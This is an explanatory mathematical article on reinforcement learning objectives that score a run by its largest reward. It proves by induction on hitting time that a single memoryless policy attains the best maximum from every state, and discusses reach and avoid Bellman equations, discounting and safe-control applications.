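# Policies that maximise the largest reward over time: existence, proof by induction on hitting time, and use in safe reinforcement learning

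## What does it mean to maximise the largest reward over time?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make decisions by trial and error. After each action, the agent's situation changes and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the new situation is. Most of the field's theory and algorithms are designed to maximise the total of these rewards. A smaller body of work maximises the largest reward instead, so a run is scored by its best moment. This suits tasks like "get to the charging station at some point", where arriving once is success and arriving again adds nothing. Scoring a run by its smallest reward suits tasks like "never hit the wall".

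Researchers in machine learning and safe control came to such objectives separately. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) trace the machine-learning work to a 2006 paper by Quah and Quek. They also describe the work in safe control, where engineers wanted robots that reach a goal without breaking a constraint. The engineers' theory, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works in continuous time and gets its values from a partial differential equation. Most of what follows needs only finite sets and discrete steps.

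### States, actions and policies

The setting comes from the proofs in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025). There are finitely many states, such as the squares of a floor plan, and finitely many actions. The transition function f is deterministic, so an agent that takes action a in state s always moves to state f(s,a). There is no opponent. Each state s has a reward r(s).

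A trajectory is the sequence of states that an agent passes through. If s_t is the state at time t and a_t is the action taken there, the next state is s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t). Trajectories are infinite, so a task that ends is modelled with an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, so it can be written as a list with one action for each state. A policy with memory can also use what happened earlier, such as by turning left at a junction on the first visit and right on the second. A memoryless policy takes the same action on every visit, so in a world without chance, an agent that returns to a state repeats the same loop forever.

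### Sum against maximum

The usual objective is the total reward over an episode, an infinite sum in which a discount factor gives later rewards less weight, or the average reward per step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) brings these forms under one definition. The max-over-time objective instead scores a trajectory by the largest r(s_t) at any time t, including the start.

Suppose two runs visit four states each, a steady run with rewards 3, 3, 3, 3 and a late run with rewards 0, 0, 0, 5. The steady run has the larger sum (12 against 5), but the late run has the larger maximum (5 against 3). Repeating a reward does not raise the maximum, and low rewards elsewhere in the run do not lower it. If the three zeros in the late run were each −100, its score would still be 5.

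Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a small grid where the route with the highest total reward differs from the route with the largest single reward. The grid has 3 rows and 12 columns, with gold mines on some squares, and the agent starts in the bottom left corner with 11 moves. Each mine gives its reward once, and moving to a square with no gold left gives a reward of −1. The bottom row gives a total of 27.5 and a largest single reward of 6, while the top row gives a total of 26.8 but includes a mine worth 9. They trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state, and with a variant designed to maximise the largest reward. In ten runs of each, ordinary Q-learning always settled on the bottom row and the variant always settled on the top row.

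Each mine gives its reward only once, so an agent maximising total reward has to know which mines it has already emptied, and its position on the grid does not contain that information. An agent maximising the largest reward does not need it, because a second visit to a mine could never raise the largest reward so far, even if the gold had been replenished.

Ranking runs by their largest reward also depends only on the order of the rewards, so any transformation that preserves this order leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking by sum can change. Cubing every reward in the two runs above gives the steady run a sum of 108 and the late run a sum of 125, which reverses their ranking by sum, while the late run still has the larger maximum (125 against 27). Veviurko and colleagues make this their main practical argument for using the maximum. Rewarding a robot only on arrival leaves it with little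 to learn from, so designers usually add a reward for getting closer. Under a sum, the robot may then do better by staying near the goal and collecting rewards of 3 than by arriving. Under the maximum, it is enough that better states have larger rewards and that the goal has the largest. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude more broadly that choosing how to combine rewards is a design decision in its own right, based on a toy environment where the preferred of three routes depends on whether they are scored by sum, mean or maximum.

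*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) turns the maximum back into a sum by tracking the largest reward so far, the running maximum, and rewarding the agent only for improvements on it. The rewards become 3, 0, 0, 0 in the steady run and 0, 0, 0, 5 in the late run, so each total equals that run's maximum. Any method for maximising sums then applies. The new reward depends on the running maximum as well as the state, so the construction has the agent remember the running maximum. It is not obvious from the construction whether the agent needs this memory when the environment is deterministic.

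### The best achievable maximum and the time it takes

For each state s, let v*(s) be the best achievable maximum: the largest score that any sequence of actions can obtain from s. In symbols,

v*(s) = max over all action sequences a_0, a_1, a_2, … of ( max over t ≥ 0 of r(s_t) ), where the trajectory starts in s.

In other words, v*(s) is the largest reward among all states the agent can reach from s, including s itself. With finitely many states, there are finitely many rewards to compare, so the maximum exists. The definition ranges over sequences of actions rather than policies, so it describes what is possible from s if the whole route can be planned in advance.

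The hitting time of a set of states along a trajectory is the first time the trajectory is in the set. The optimal hitting time τ_s is the fewest steps in which the agent can get from s to a state with reward v*(s), the largest reward reachable from s. It is 0 exactly when s itself has that reward. It is at most the number of states minus one, because a shortest route never visits a state twice. Sharpless and colleagues define τ_s in their appendix and use it to prove that one policy can be best from every state.

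A chain of four states, s0 to s3, makes these definitions concrete. (The labels s0 to s3 name places; s_t is still whatever state the agent occupies at time t.)

| State | Reward r | Possible moves | v* | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | stay, or go to s1 | 5 | 3 |
| s1 | 2 | back to s0, or on to s2 | 5 | 2 |
| s2 | 1 | back to s1, or on to s3 | 5 | 1 |
| s3 | 5 | none (absorbing) | 5 | 0 |

An agent that stays in s0 forever scores 0. One that alternates between s0 and s1 receives rewards 0, 2, 0, 2, … and scores 2. One that always moves on receives 0, 2, 1, 5, 5, … and scores 5, but must accept a drop from 2 to 1 on the way. Every state can reach s3, so v* is 5 everywhere, and only the hitting times 3, 2, 1 and 0 show which states are closer to s3.

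### Goals, hazards and the meaning of the sign

We can express a task that an agent either achieves or fails by making r positive at the goal and zero or negative everywhere else. The largest reward along a trajectory is then positive if and only if the trajectory enters the goal at some time, and v*(s) is positive if and only if the agent can reach the goal from s. With this choice of r, v* is the reach value.

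For a robot looking for its charger, r(s) might be 1 minus its distance from the charger in metres, so that the goal is the region less than a metre away. A reach value of 0.4 means that the robot can get within 60 centimetres of the charger, while −2 means that it can get no nearer than 3 metres. The sign shows whether the robot can reach the goal, and the size shows the margin by which it succeeds or fails. In the chain, s1, s2 and s3 all have positive rewards, so "reach the goal" would only mean "be anywhere other than s0". If only s3 should count as the goal, subtracting 4 from every reward gives −4, −2, −3 and 1. The reach value then becomes 1 everywhere, and the hitting times do not change.

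The avoid objective uses the minimum over time instead of the maximum. Let q be positive outside the hazard and zero or negative inside it. The score of a trajectory is the smallest q(s_t) over all times, and the avoid value of s is the largest score that any sequence of actions can obtain from s. This value is positive exactly when the agent can stay out of the hazard for ever. Equivalently, we can define a penalty p = −q, and the agent then tries to minimise its largest penalty over time.

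The avoid value of a state can differ from q at that state. Suppose q is the distance to a wall that blocks the whole road, and a car is 5 metres from the wall, driving towards it at 30 metres per second. Here q is 5, but no braking or steering can prevent a crash, so the avoid value is not positive. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) defines the safe set as the states from which a controller can keep the system out of the failure region indefinitely. The car is outside this set even though it has not yet hit the wall.

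Reaching a goal and avoiding a hazard are not fully symmetric. An agent succeeds at reaching its goal the moment it arrives, and nothing that happens later can undo that. Avoidance can also fail in a single moment, but it succeeds only if the agent stays clear of the hazard for ever, so there is no step at which success is certain. Reaching therefore has a natural measure of time, the number of steps left until success, which successful avoidance lacks.

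Sign conventions vary across the literature, so they are worth checking first. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention used here, in which a positive score means the task is achieved. It also includes a final time and allows goals and obstacles to move. Hsu and colleagues use the opposite convention, with a target function that is zero or negative at the goal, a failure function that is positive in the hazard, and a controller that minimises. A positive value is also undesirable in the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024). The mathematics is the same after a change of sign, except that maxima become minima throughout.

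### Where such objectives arise

The standard example of the reach objective is a robot that has to get somewhere. Another is the search for new drug molecules, where a chemist wants the best compound found along the way, not a good average. The standard example of the avoid objective is collision avoidance. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, treat a car and an obstacle as two rectangles and compute a signed margin between them, which is positive when they overlap. They combine this margin with a measure of the car's stability, because a swerve that misses the obstacle may end in a spin. They then check whether the car can keep the combined number on the safe side over a stretch of future driving. They tested the resulting controller in a real vehicle on slippery ground. Ganai and colleagues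 list other uses, including drones in wind, four-legged robots and simulated fighter jets. Nägele and colleagues mention a use that isn't about safety, network routing, where a path's capacity is that of its narrowest link, so the best path is the one with the largest minimum. Engineers also combine reach and avoid objectives to score instructions in temporal logic, a formal language with words for "eventually" and "always".

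### One rule for every state

In all these applications the engineer wants a policy, but v* only gives the best value attainable from each state separately. Some sequence of actions attains v*(s) from s, but the sequences for two different states may choose different actions in a state they both visit. The central question is whether one fixed, memoryless policy can attain v*(s) from every state s.

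The chain has two choices at each of s0, s1 and s2, hence eight memoryless policies, and exactly one of them, always moving on, scores 5 from every start. However, combining the first actions of optimal plans doesn't always produce this policy. From s0, the plan "stay once, then move on three times" also attains the best achievable maximum of 5. Suppose an engineer builds a policy by assigning each state the first action of some optimal plan from that state, and picks this plan for s0. Starting from s0, the agent then stays there forever and scores 0, even though every plan the engineer used was optimal. To prove that a good policy exists, we must specify which plans to copy from and show why their first actions, when combined, reach the largest reward.

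## Does one memoryless policy attain the best maximum from every state?

In a deterministic world with finitely many states and actions, yes. Sharpless and colleagues prove the result as a lemma on the way to their theorems about agents with two goals:

There is a memoryless policy π such that, for every state s, the trajectory that starts in s and follows π has largest reward v*(s).

By the theorem, a single memoryless policy attains the best maximum from every starting state. It is much easier to show that each state s has its own memoryless policy that attains v*(s). A shortest route from s to a state with reward v*(s) never visits a state twice, so it never needs two different actions in the same state. We can therefore write the route as a policy and choose actions for the other states arbitrarily. But a policy written for one starting state may not attain the best maximum from another.

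The agent also does not have to remember its running maximum. Suppose it arrives in s with a running maximum of M. The best final score it can still get is the larger of M and v*(s). π achieves this score without using M to choose actions, because the agent already has M and π attains v*(s) from s. π is therefore optimal over histories, which Sharpless and colleagues (2026) define in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* as doing as well as possible after any past, including one full of bad decisions.

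### Ties and the greedy policy

It is not enough for π to be greedy, that is, to always move to a successor with the highest v*. Some greedy policies fall far short of the best maximum, even though every greedy policy is optimal for ordinary discounted sums.

In the previous section's chain, v* is 5 in every state, so all actions tie and all eight memoryless policies are greedy. These include policies that stay in s0 or keep returning to it, and the values alone don't distinguish them from the policy that always moves on.

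An even smaller example comes from So and colleagues. There are two states, 0 and 1, the agent chooses freely which to occupy next, and the task is to reach state 1. The agent can always do this in one step, so both actions always have the best possible value. But an agent that starts in state 0 and keeps choosing 0 never reaches state 1. The value doesn't change when the agent puts the task off, so a policy based only on the value can put it off for ever.

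The avoid objective does not have this problem, as Sharpless and colleagues show in a short separate lemma. Let w(s) be the avoid value of s. The plan that attains w(s) leads to a successor whose avoid value is at least w(s), so w never falls if the agent always picks the successor with the highest w. Also, q(s_t) ≥ w(s_t), because the minimum over time includes the present. Therefore q(s_t) ≥ w(s_t) ≥ w(s_0) at every time t, and the smallest q along the run is at least w(s_0), the best possible value from s_0. This holds however the agent breaks ties. When the objective is to reach a goal, keeping the value from falling is not enough, because the agent may never get there.

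A greedy policy for the maximum can fail only by looping. Until the agent receives the best attainable reward, v*, that reward still lies ahead, so some successor state also has value v* and a greedy move leads to such a state. An agent that never receives this reward must eventually repeat a cycle, because there are finitely many states. If no such cycle exists, every greedy policy is optimal.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove a theorem of this kind for environments with random transitions, where the agent maximises its probability of reaching a target. They show that every greedy policy is optimal, however it breaks ties, if there is no region of non-terminal states in which the agent can remain for ever. The chain violates this condition, since the agent can remain among s0, s1 and s2. The standard remedy is to collapse such a region into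 a single state whose only actions are the ways out. This would reduce the chain to two states with one move between them and remove the ties, but finding a way from s0 to the exit at s2 would still be a reachability problem.

### The proof

Sharpless and colleagues break the ties with the optimal hitting time τ_s. For each state s, they choose a plan, an action sequence that reaches a reward of v*(s) in exactly τ_s steps, and define π(s) as its first action. After moving, the agent discards the rest of that plan and takes the first action of the plan for its new state.

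The proof establishes a slightly stronger claim than the theorem, that an agent following π from s is in a state with reward v*(s) at time τ_s. The theorem follows because no trajectory from s can score more than v*(s). The proof is by induction on τ_s. It first proves the claim for states with hitting time 0, then shows that if the claim holds for all hitting times up to n, it holds for n + 1.

If τ_s = 0, then s has reward v*(s). The agent receives that reward at time 0, so the claim holds whatever π does next.

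Suppose the claim holds for every state with hitting time at most n, and take a state x with τ_x = n + 1. We compare x with y = f(x, π(x)), the next state under π.

1. *The value stays the same.* Whatever the agent can reach from y, it can also reach from x by going through y, so v*(y) ≤ v*(x). In the other direction, y is the first stop on the plan for x, and the rest of that plan leads from y to a reward of v*(x). So v*(y) ≥ v*(x), and the two are equal.
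2. *The hitting time of y is at most n.* The rest of the plan for x takes n steps from y and ends at a reward of v*(x), which equals v*(y).
3. *The hitting time of y is not less than n.* Suppose the agent could get from y to a reward of v*(y) in m steps, with m less than n. It could then start in x, take the action π(x), and continue along this shorter route. It would meet a reward of v*(x) after m + 1 steps, which is fewer than n + 1. But n + 1 is τ_x, the fewest steps possible, so this is a contradiction.

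Hence τ_y = n, so by the induction assumption an agent following π from y receives a reward of v*(y) at time n. From x, the agent reaches y after one step, so it receives this reward, which equals v*(x), at time n + 1. This completes the proof.

Step 3 is needed only to show that π reaches the best reward as early as any plan could, from every starting state. To show that π attains v*(s) at some time, it is enough to know that τ_y ≤ n, since the induction assumption covers all hitting times up to n.

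In the chain, s3 has hitting time 0, so there is nothing to prove there. The shortest plan to s3 takes one move from s2, two from s1 and three from s0. Each plan begins with "move on", so π(s2), π(s1) and π(s0) are all "move on". An agent that starts in s0 therefore passes through states with hitting times 3, 2, 1 and 0, and v* is 5 in each of them.

### Why separately chosen plans fit together

The engineer at the end of the previous section also copied first actions from optimal plans, but the agent got stuck in s0 because the plan chosen there begins by staying once. The construction above excludes that plan because it takes four steps, and τ is 3 in s0.

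The whole argument depends on choosing shortest plans. An agent that carries out one plan from beginning to end has one fewer step left after each action. An agent following π switches to a new plan after every action, and without this requirement the new plan could have any number of steps left. After the engineer's agent has stayed once in s0, its old plan has three steps left, but because it is in s0 again, it restarts the same plan with four steps left. This happens after every move, so the number of steps left never falls.

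The construction allows only shortest plans, so all the plans it allows for y have the same length, τ_y. The proof shows that τ_y is one less than τ_x, so changing plans on arrival at y can't undo progress.

The plans need not agree about anything else. Suppose A leads only to B, and B leads to two absorbing states, C and D, each with a reward of 5. The plan chosen for A might be "go to B, then to C", while the plan chosen for B is "go to D". Under π, an agent starting in A ends in D instead of C, but still receives a reward of 5 at time 2.

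The same problem and solution appeared earlier in work on games. *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (2012) considers a player who takes turns with an opponent and wants to reach a winning set of states. The paper notes that a strategy that only keeps the player in the region from which it can win may never reach a winning state. The solution is to rank each state by the number of turns in which the player can win from it, and to use a strategy that lowers the rank. Without an opponent, this rank is the hitting time.

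### What the proof needs

The proof uses the finiteness of the state space only to guarantee that v*(s) is the reward of some state that the agent can reach in finitely many steps. τ_s is then a whole number, so the induction works. The proof does not otherwise depend on the number of states, or on the number of actions.

The theorem can hold even with infinitely many states and no upper bound on the hitting times. For example, suppose an agent on the integers can step left or right and gets a reward of 1 at zero and 0 everywhere else. From −1,000,000 it needs a million steps to reach zero, but the hitting time from each state is finite, so the theorem applies. Walking towards zero attains the best maximum from every state.

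Instead of finitely many states, So and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the reward takes finitely many values. The states may then form a continuum, such as all positions and speeds of a drone. One of the finitely many reward values is the largest that the agent can attain, and the agent reaches it at some definite step. A reward of 1 in the goal and 0 outside meets the assumption. The charger reward from the previous section, 1 minus the distance in metres, does not, because it takes a continuum of values. In a room of limited size, an engineer could round the distance to the nearest centimetre, which leaves finitely many values and keeps nearly all of the information about the margin.

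The best maximum may not be attainable from some states, as a later section discusses, but one memoryless policy is still optimal from every state where it is attainable. If the agent can attain v*(x) from x, step 1 shows that it can attain the same value from the next state y, so the induction stays within the set of states where an optimal plan exists.

*Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) contains a much harder theorem of the same form, which allows chance, an opponent and countably infinitely many states. If each state has finitely many successors and the opponent has no moves that raise the value for the player, one memoryless strategy is optimal from every state that has an optimal strategy. The paper also shows that, in these games, a memoryless strategy can come within any chosen margin of the best value from finitely many starting states,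 but there isn't always one that does so from all of them.

The proof assumes determinism, so the action π(x) takes the agent from x to one known state, y, and the rest of the plan for x starts there. It also assumes that the agent has unlimited time, which is easier to overlook.

Suppose every run lasts four moves. State u leads only to w, and w leads only to x. From x, the agent can step to an absorbing state with a reward of 3, or take a corridor that reaches an absorbing state with a reward of 5 after three moves. All other rewards are 0. An agent that starts in x should take the corridor and score 5. An agent that starts in u reaches x with only two moves left, so it should take the 3. No memoryless policy does both. The proof fails at step 1, because u leads straight to w, yet w can reach the reward of 5 within four moves and u cannot. If the agent can see how many moves remain, one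 policy can attain the best maximum from every state.

### Building the policy backwards

The proof assumes the shortest plans are given. When the transition function is known, a breadth-first search backwards from the best states finds the first action of each plan without constructing the whole plan.

1. Among the states that have no label yet, find the largest reward, ρ. Give each unlabelled state with this reward the label (ρ, 0).
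2. Find every unlabelled state with a move into a state labelled (ρ, 0). Label it (ρ, 1) and record the move. Then do the same for unlabelled states with a move into a state labelled (ρ, 1), giving them the label (ρ, 2), and continue until there are no more to add.
3. If some states still have no label, go back to step 1.

When the search ends, each state s has the label (v*(s), τ_s), and the recorded moves form the policy. States with a hitting time of 0 have no recorded move, so the policy may take any action there. The search is correct because, when a round ends, no unlabelled state can reach the reward ρ. If one could, its route would include a step from an unlabelled state to a labelled one, and the search would already have labelled the first of these. The unlabelled states can therefore reach only each other, and the next round is the same problem with fewer states.

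With two more states, the chain takes two rounds to label. The state s4 is a pit with a reward of 3, which the agent can fall into from s1 but can't leave. The state s5 has a reward of 0, and its only move is into the pit. The first round starts from s3 and labels s3, s2, s1 and s0 with (5, 0), (5, 1), (5, 2) and (5, 3). The move it records for s1 leads to s2, even though s2 has a reward of 1 and the pit has a reward of 3. The second round labels the pit (3, 0) and s5 (3, 1), because the agent can't reach a reward above 3 from either state.

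In games on graphs, the set of states that one round labels is called the attractor of its starting states. *Strategy Iteration using Non-Deterministic Strategies for Solving Parity Games* (2008) defines it for two players. A state where the player moves joins the next layer if at least one of its moves leads into the existing layers, and a state where the opponent moves joins only if all of them do. The paper also allows a strategy to keep several moves in each state if each lowers the rank. The player then reaches the target without repeating a state, whichever of these moves it picks. Ties between equally short routes can therefore be broken arbitrarily, unlike ties in v*.

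The search takes little time because it looks at each transition once. *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) states that computing an attractor takes time proportional to the number of edges that enter it, and cites work from 1980 and 1981 for this. It cites a 1998 source for the fact that the player can reach the target with a memoryless strategy. So the theorem was known by 1998 for a single goal. The hitting-time proof extends it to any reward function on the states, which Sharpless and colleagues need because they later apply it to a reward built from two others.

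So and colleagues arrive at the same policy by way of deadlines. They give the agent a timer that counts down by one on each step, and ask for the largest reward it can meet before time runs out. In the chain, the answers for the first few deadlines are:

| Steps allowed | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

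Each entry is the larger of the state's own reward and the largest entry among its successors in the row above. The entry for state s first equals v* in row τ_s, so the hitting times, from right to left in the table, are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

With the timer set to exactly τ_s, a greedy choice works. An agent in s0 with three steps allowed compares what it could achieve with two steps left, which is 2 if it stays and 5 if it moves to s1. There is no tie, and it moves on. With four steps allowed, both options would be worth 5 and the tie would be back. A deadline that is just long enough leaves no time to waste. So and colleagues therefore store, for each state, the best action in the first row where its value is final, and then throw the timer away. They prove that the resulting memoryless policy is optimal. (Discounting, which makes a later arrival worth a little less, is another way to break the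 ties.)

An entry in the table can stay the same from one row to the next and still rise later. The entry for s0, for example, is 2 in two successive rows before it rises to 5. Once a whole row repeats, all later rows will be the same and the table is complete. A stored action needs to be replaced only when the entry for its state strictly increases.

An agent that doesn't know the transition function can't search backwards through the whole state space, but it can work backwards through its own experience. Chang and Bansal compare two versions of a Q-learning algorithm for reaching a target. One updates its estimates in the order it visits the states, and the other waits until the episode ends and updates them in reverse. On a benchmark where the target is 76 steps from the start, the forward version had learned nothing about the starting state's value after 280 million samples, even though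 every episode reached the target. The reverse version learned the exact value within 215 samples.

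## Which equation does the best maximum satisfy, and what does discounting change?

The proof in the previous section compares whole plans by their length. Most learning algorithms instead store one number for each state and correct it by looking one step ahead. This requires a Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.

For the largest reward over time, we get this equation by splitting a run after its first state. The largest reward in a run from s is either r(s), which the agent has already received, or the largest reward in the rest of the run, which starts in a successor f(s,a). The agent can choose the best a and then do as well as possible from there, so v* satisfies

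v(s) = max{ r(s), max_a v(f(s,a)) }.

We call this the reach equation. In the earlier four-state chain (rewards 0, 2, 1 and 5 in s0 to s3), the equation for s1 is v(s1) = max{2, v(s0), v(s2)}. It holds for v*, since 5 = max{2, 5, 5}.

### The reach equation has too many solutions

The reach equation also holds for functions that have little to do with the task. If c is any number at or above the largest reward and v(s) = c everywhere, then max{r(s), c} = c in every state, so v is a solution. For example, a value of 7 in every state of the chain solves the equation, although no state has a reward of 7. A solution can also be wrong in only some states, such as one with 7 in s0, s1 and s2 and the correct 5 in s3. The 7 in s1 then satisfies the equation because s2 has a 7, and vice versa.

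v* is the least of all the solutions. To see this, let v be any solution. The equation implies that v(s) ≥ r(s), and that v(s) ≥ v(f(s,a)) for every action a. Along any trajectory from s, v therefore never rises, so v(s) ≥ v(s_t) ≥ r(s_t) at every time t. No trajectory from s meets a reward above v(s), which means that v*(s) ≤ v(s).

A solution v can exceed v* because of loops, which also trapped the greedy policies in the previous section. Suppose v(s) > v*(s). Then v(s) is also larger than r(s), so it must equal v(s') for some successor s'. Since v*(s') is at most v*(s), v is too high at s' as well, and the same argument applies there. With finitely many states, this sequence of overvalued states eventually repeats. The values around the resulting loop can satisfy the equation even though no reward that large can be reached.

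We can find the least solution by starting low. Set v_0 = r and apply the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly:

v_(k+1)(s) = max{ r(s), max_a v_k(f(s,a)) }.

As in the previous section's table of deadlines, v_k(s) is the largest reward within k steps of s, and it first equals v*(s) when k = τ_s. Every state therefore reaches its final value within n − 1 rounds, where n is the number of states. Any other starting guess that never exceeds v* also leads to v*, because one round raises it to at least r.

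If the initial estimates are too high, a loop can prevent the update from ever correcting them. For example, if every state of the chain starts at 7, every state stays at 7. This is a serious problem for a learning algorithm, because its first estimates are often arbitrary.

### The avoid equation needs its greatest solution

For the avoid objective, where q is positive outside the hazard and the score is the smallest q over time, the same split after the first state gives

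w(s) = min{ q(s), max_a w(f(s,a)) }.

This equation also has extra solutions, but here they lie below the avoid value, which is the greatest solution. Every constant at or below the smallest value of q is a solution.

The proof extends the lemma of Sharpless and colleagues from the previous section, which showed that every greedy policy is optimal for the avoid value. Their argument relies only on w(s) ≤ q(s) and on some successor s′ of s having w(s′) ≥ w(s). Every solution w of the avoid equation has both properties, so an agent that is greedy for w scores at least w(s_0) from s_0. The avoid value of s_0 is therefore at least w(s_0).

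Even a wrong solution of the avoid equation is therefore useful. If it is positive in s, the agent can avoid the hazard forever from s by following a greedy policy for that solution. A wrong solution of the reach equation can't show that the agent can reach the goal, because it lies above v*. It can only rule this out, since the goal can't be reached from s if any solution is zero or negative there.

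It may seem odd that two mirror-image objectives behave so differently. Changing the signs shows why. With p = −q and u = −w, the avoid equation becomes

u(s) = max{ p(s), min_a u(f(s,a)) }.

This is the reach equation with a minimum over actions instead of a maximum, because the agent wants to keep the largest p low. The difference matters in a loop. An avoiding agent that circles for ever among states with q at least 3 scores 3, so a value of 3 supported by the loop is correct. But a reaching agent that circles among states it values at 7 never receives 7, so a value of 7 supported only by the loop is wrong.

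If the policy is fixed, the agent has no choice to make and the two equations are exact mirror images. For example, *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the safety of a humanoid robot's existing walking policy. The safety signal is positive when the robot is in trouble, and a state's value is the largest signal that will ever follow it. This gives the reach equation with one action per state, and the correct value is again the least solution.

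To find the greatest solution of the avoid equation, we start from w_0 = q and iterate downwards. After k rounds, w_k(s) is the largest minimum of q that the agent can secure over the next k steps from s. The iteration needs at most n rounds because, for any level c, the set of states with w_k at or above c can only shrink, and once it stays the same for one round it never changes again.

Stopping the reach iteration after k iterations can leave the value too low, but the agent can still attain that value with a plan of at most k steps. Stopping the avoid iteration early can leave the value too high, because the agent may be able to stay clear of the hazard for k steps even when a crash at step k + 1 is already inevitable. Discounting also makes reach values too low and avoid values too high.

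### A discount makes the solution unique

The effect of a bad first guess would vanish with repeated updates if the update were a contraction. An update is a contraction if, for some fixed κ < 1, it always reduces the distance between two value functions to at most κ times what it was, where the distance is the largest difference between them in any state. As Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from any start. The undiscounted update is not a contraction, because it leaves the constants 7 and 8 in the chain 1 apart.

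Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted update for the avoid objective that solves this problem. It remains the usual starting point, including for *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its reach version is

V(s) = (1−γ) r(s) + γ max{ r(s), max_a V(f(s,a)) },

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this is the reach equation, and with γ = 0 the value of a state is just its own reward.

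The right-hand side is a contraction with κ = γ. Suppose two functions V and V′ differ by at most D in every state. Their largest values among the successors of s also differ by at most D, since a maximum can't change by more than the numbers it is taken over. Taking the maximum of each with r(s) doesn't increase the difference. Multiplying by γ reduces the bound to γD, and adding (1−γ) r(s) to both leaves the difference unchanged.

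If we start with a value of 7 in every state of the chain and set γ = 0.9, the excess in s3 is 2, then 1.8, then 1.62, and so on towards zero. The number of rounds needed to guarantee that the largest error shrinks a hundredfold rises from 44 at γ = 0.9 to 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999.

In the chain with γ = 0.9, the solution is:

| State | Reward r | v* | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
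| s3 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 | 5 |
| s2 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 | 4.6 |
| s1 | 2 | 5 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4.6 | 4.34 |
| s0 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 4.34 | 3.906 |

Discounting removes the ties. In s0, staying has a value of 3.906 and moving on has 4.34. In s1, going back has 3.906 and moving on has 4.6. In s2, moving on has 5 and the other action has 4.34. The only greedy policy is now the optimal one, which always moves on.

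### What the discounted value measures

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues for inserting the discount "ad hoc". It is not obvious what the new value measures. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With probability 1−γ the episode ends and the agent keeps r(s). Otherwise, later rewards also count towards the maximum.

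Treating discounting as a chance that the run ends at each step is a helpful way to remember the formula, but V is not exactly the expected largest reward of such a run. In the chain, a run from s1 ends in s1 with probability 0.1, ends in s2 with probability 0.09 and reaches s3 with probability 0.81. Its largest reward is 2 in the first two cases and 5 in the third, so the expected largest reward is 4.43, while the discounted value is 4.34. They differ because the equation compares r(s) with an average over possible futures, whereas the expectation compares r(s) with each future before averaging. A run that ends in s2 therefore counts as 1 in V, although the agent already received a reward of 2 in s1.

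We can find the exact meaning by rearranging the equation as

V(s) = max{ r(s), (1−γ) r(s) + γ max_a V(f(s,a)) }.

The agent can now be thought of as deciding when to stop. If it stops in s, it scores r(s). If it goes on, r(s) counts with a weight of 1−γ and everything later with a weight of γ. A route that stops after k steps therefore scores

(1−γ) [ r(s_0) + γ r(s_1) + … + γ^(k−1) r(s_(k−1)) ] + γ^k r(s_k),

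and V(s) is the best such score over all routes and stopping times. These best scores satisfy the rearranged equation, and it has only one solution, so they must equal V. For s1 in the chain, stopping in s3 gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.34, as in the table.

The weights add up to 1, so this score is a weighted average of the rewards along the route. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to V. This shift will matter when the sign of V shows whether a goal is reachable.

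The formula also shows how discounting ranks routes that reach the same maximum. A route that ends at a reward of v*(s) scores v*(s) minus (1−γ) times the discounted sum of the shortfalls v*(s) − r(s_t) along the way. If all the states before the goal have the same reward, the shortest route has the smallest sum and scores highest. With unequal rewards, a longer route can score higher. Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 5 in two steps through a state with reward −10, or in three steps through two states with reward 4. At γ = 0.9, the first state is worth 3.5 on the short route and 4.81 on the long route, so a greedy agent takes the long route. It still attains the maximum, but one step later than the policy built from hitting times.

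### How large is the error?

Since V(s) is a weighted average of rewards that the agent can reach from s, it is never above v*(s). To see how far below it can be, let the agent take a shortest route to a reward of v*(s) and stop there. This reward has a weight of γ^τ, where τ is the optimal hitting time τ_s. The remaining weight, 1−γ^τ, falls on rewards that are no lower than the smallest reward of all, r_min. Hence V(s) ≥ γ^τ v*(s) + (1−γ^τ) r_min, or

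v*(s) − V(s) ≤ (1−γ^τ)(v*(s) − r_min).

For s0 in the chain at γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.271 × 5 = 1.355, and the actual error is 1.094. The bound is larger because it treats the rewards of 2 and 1 on the way as 0.

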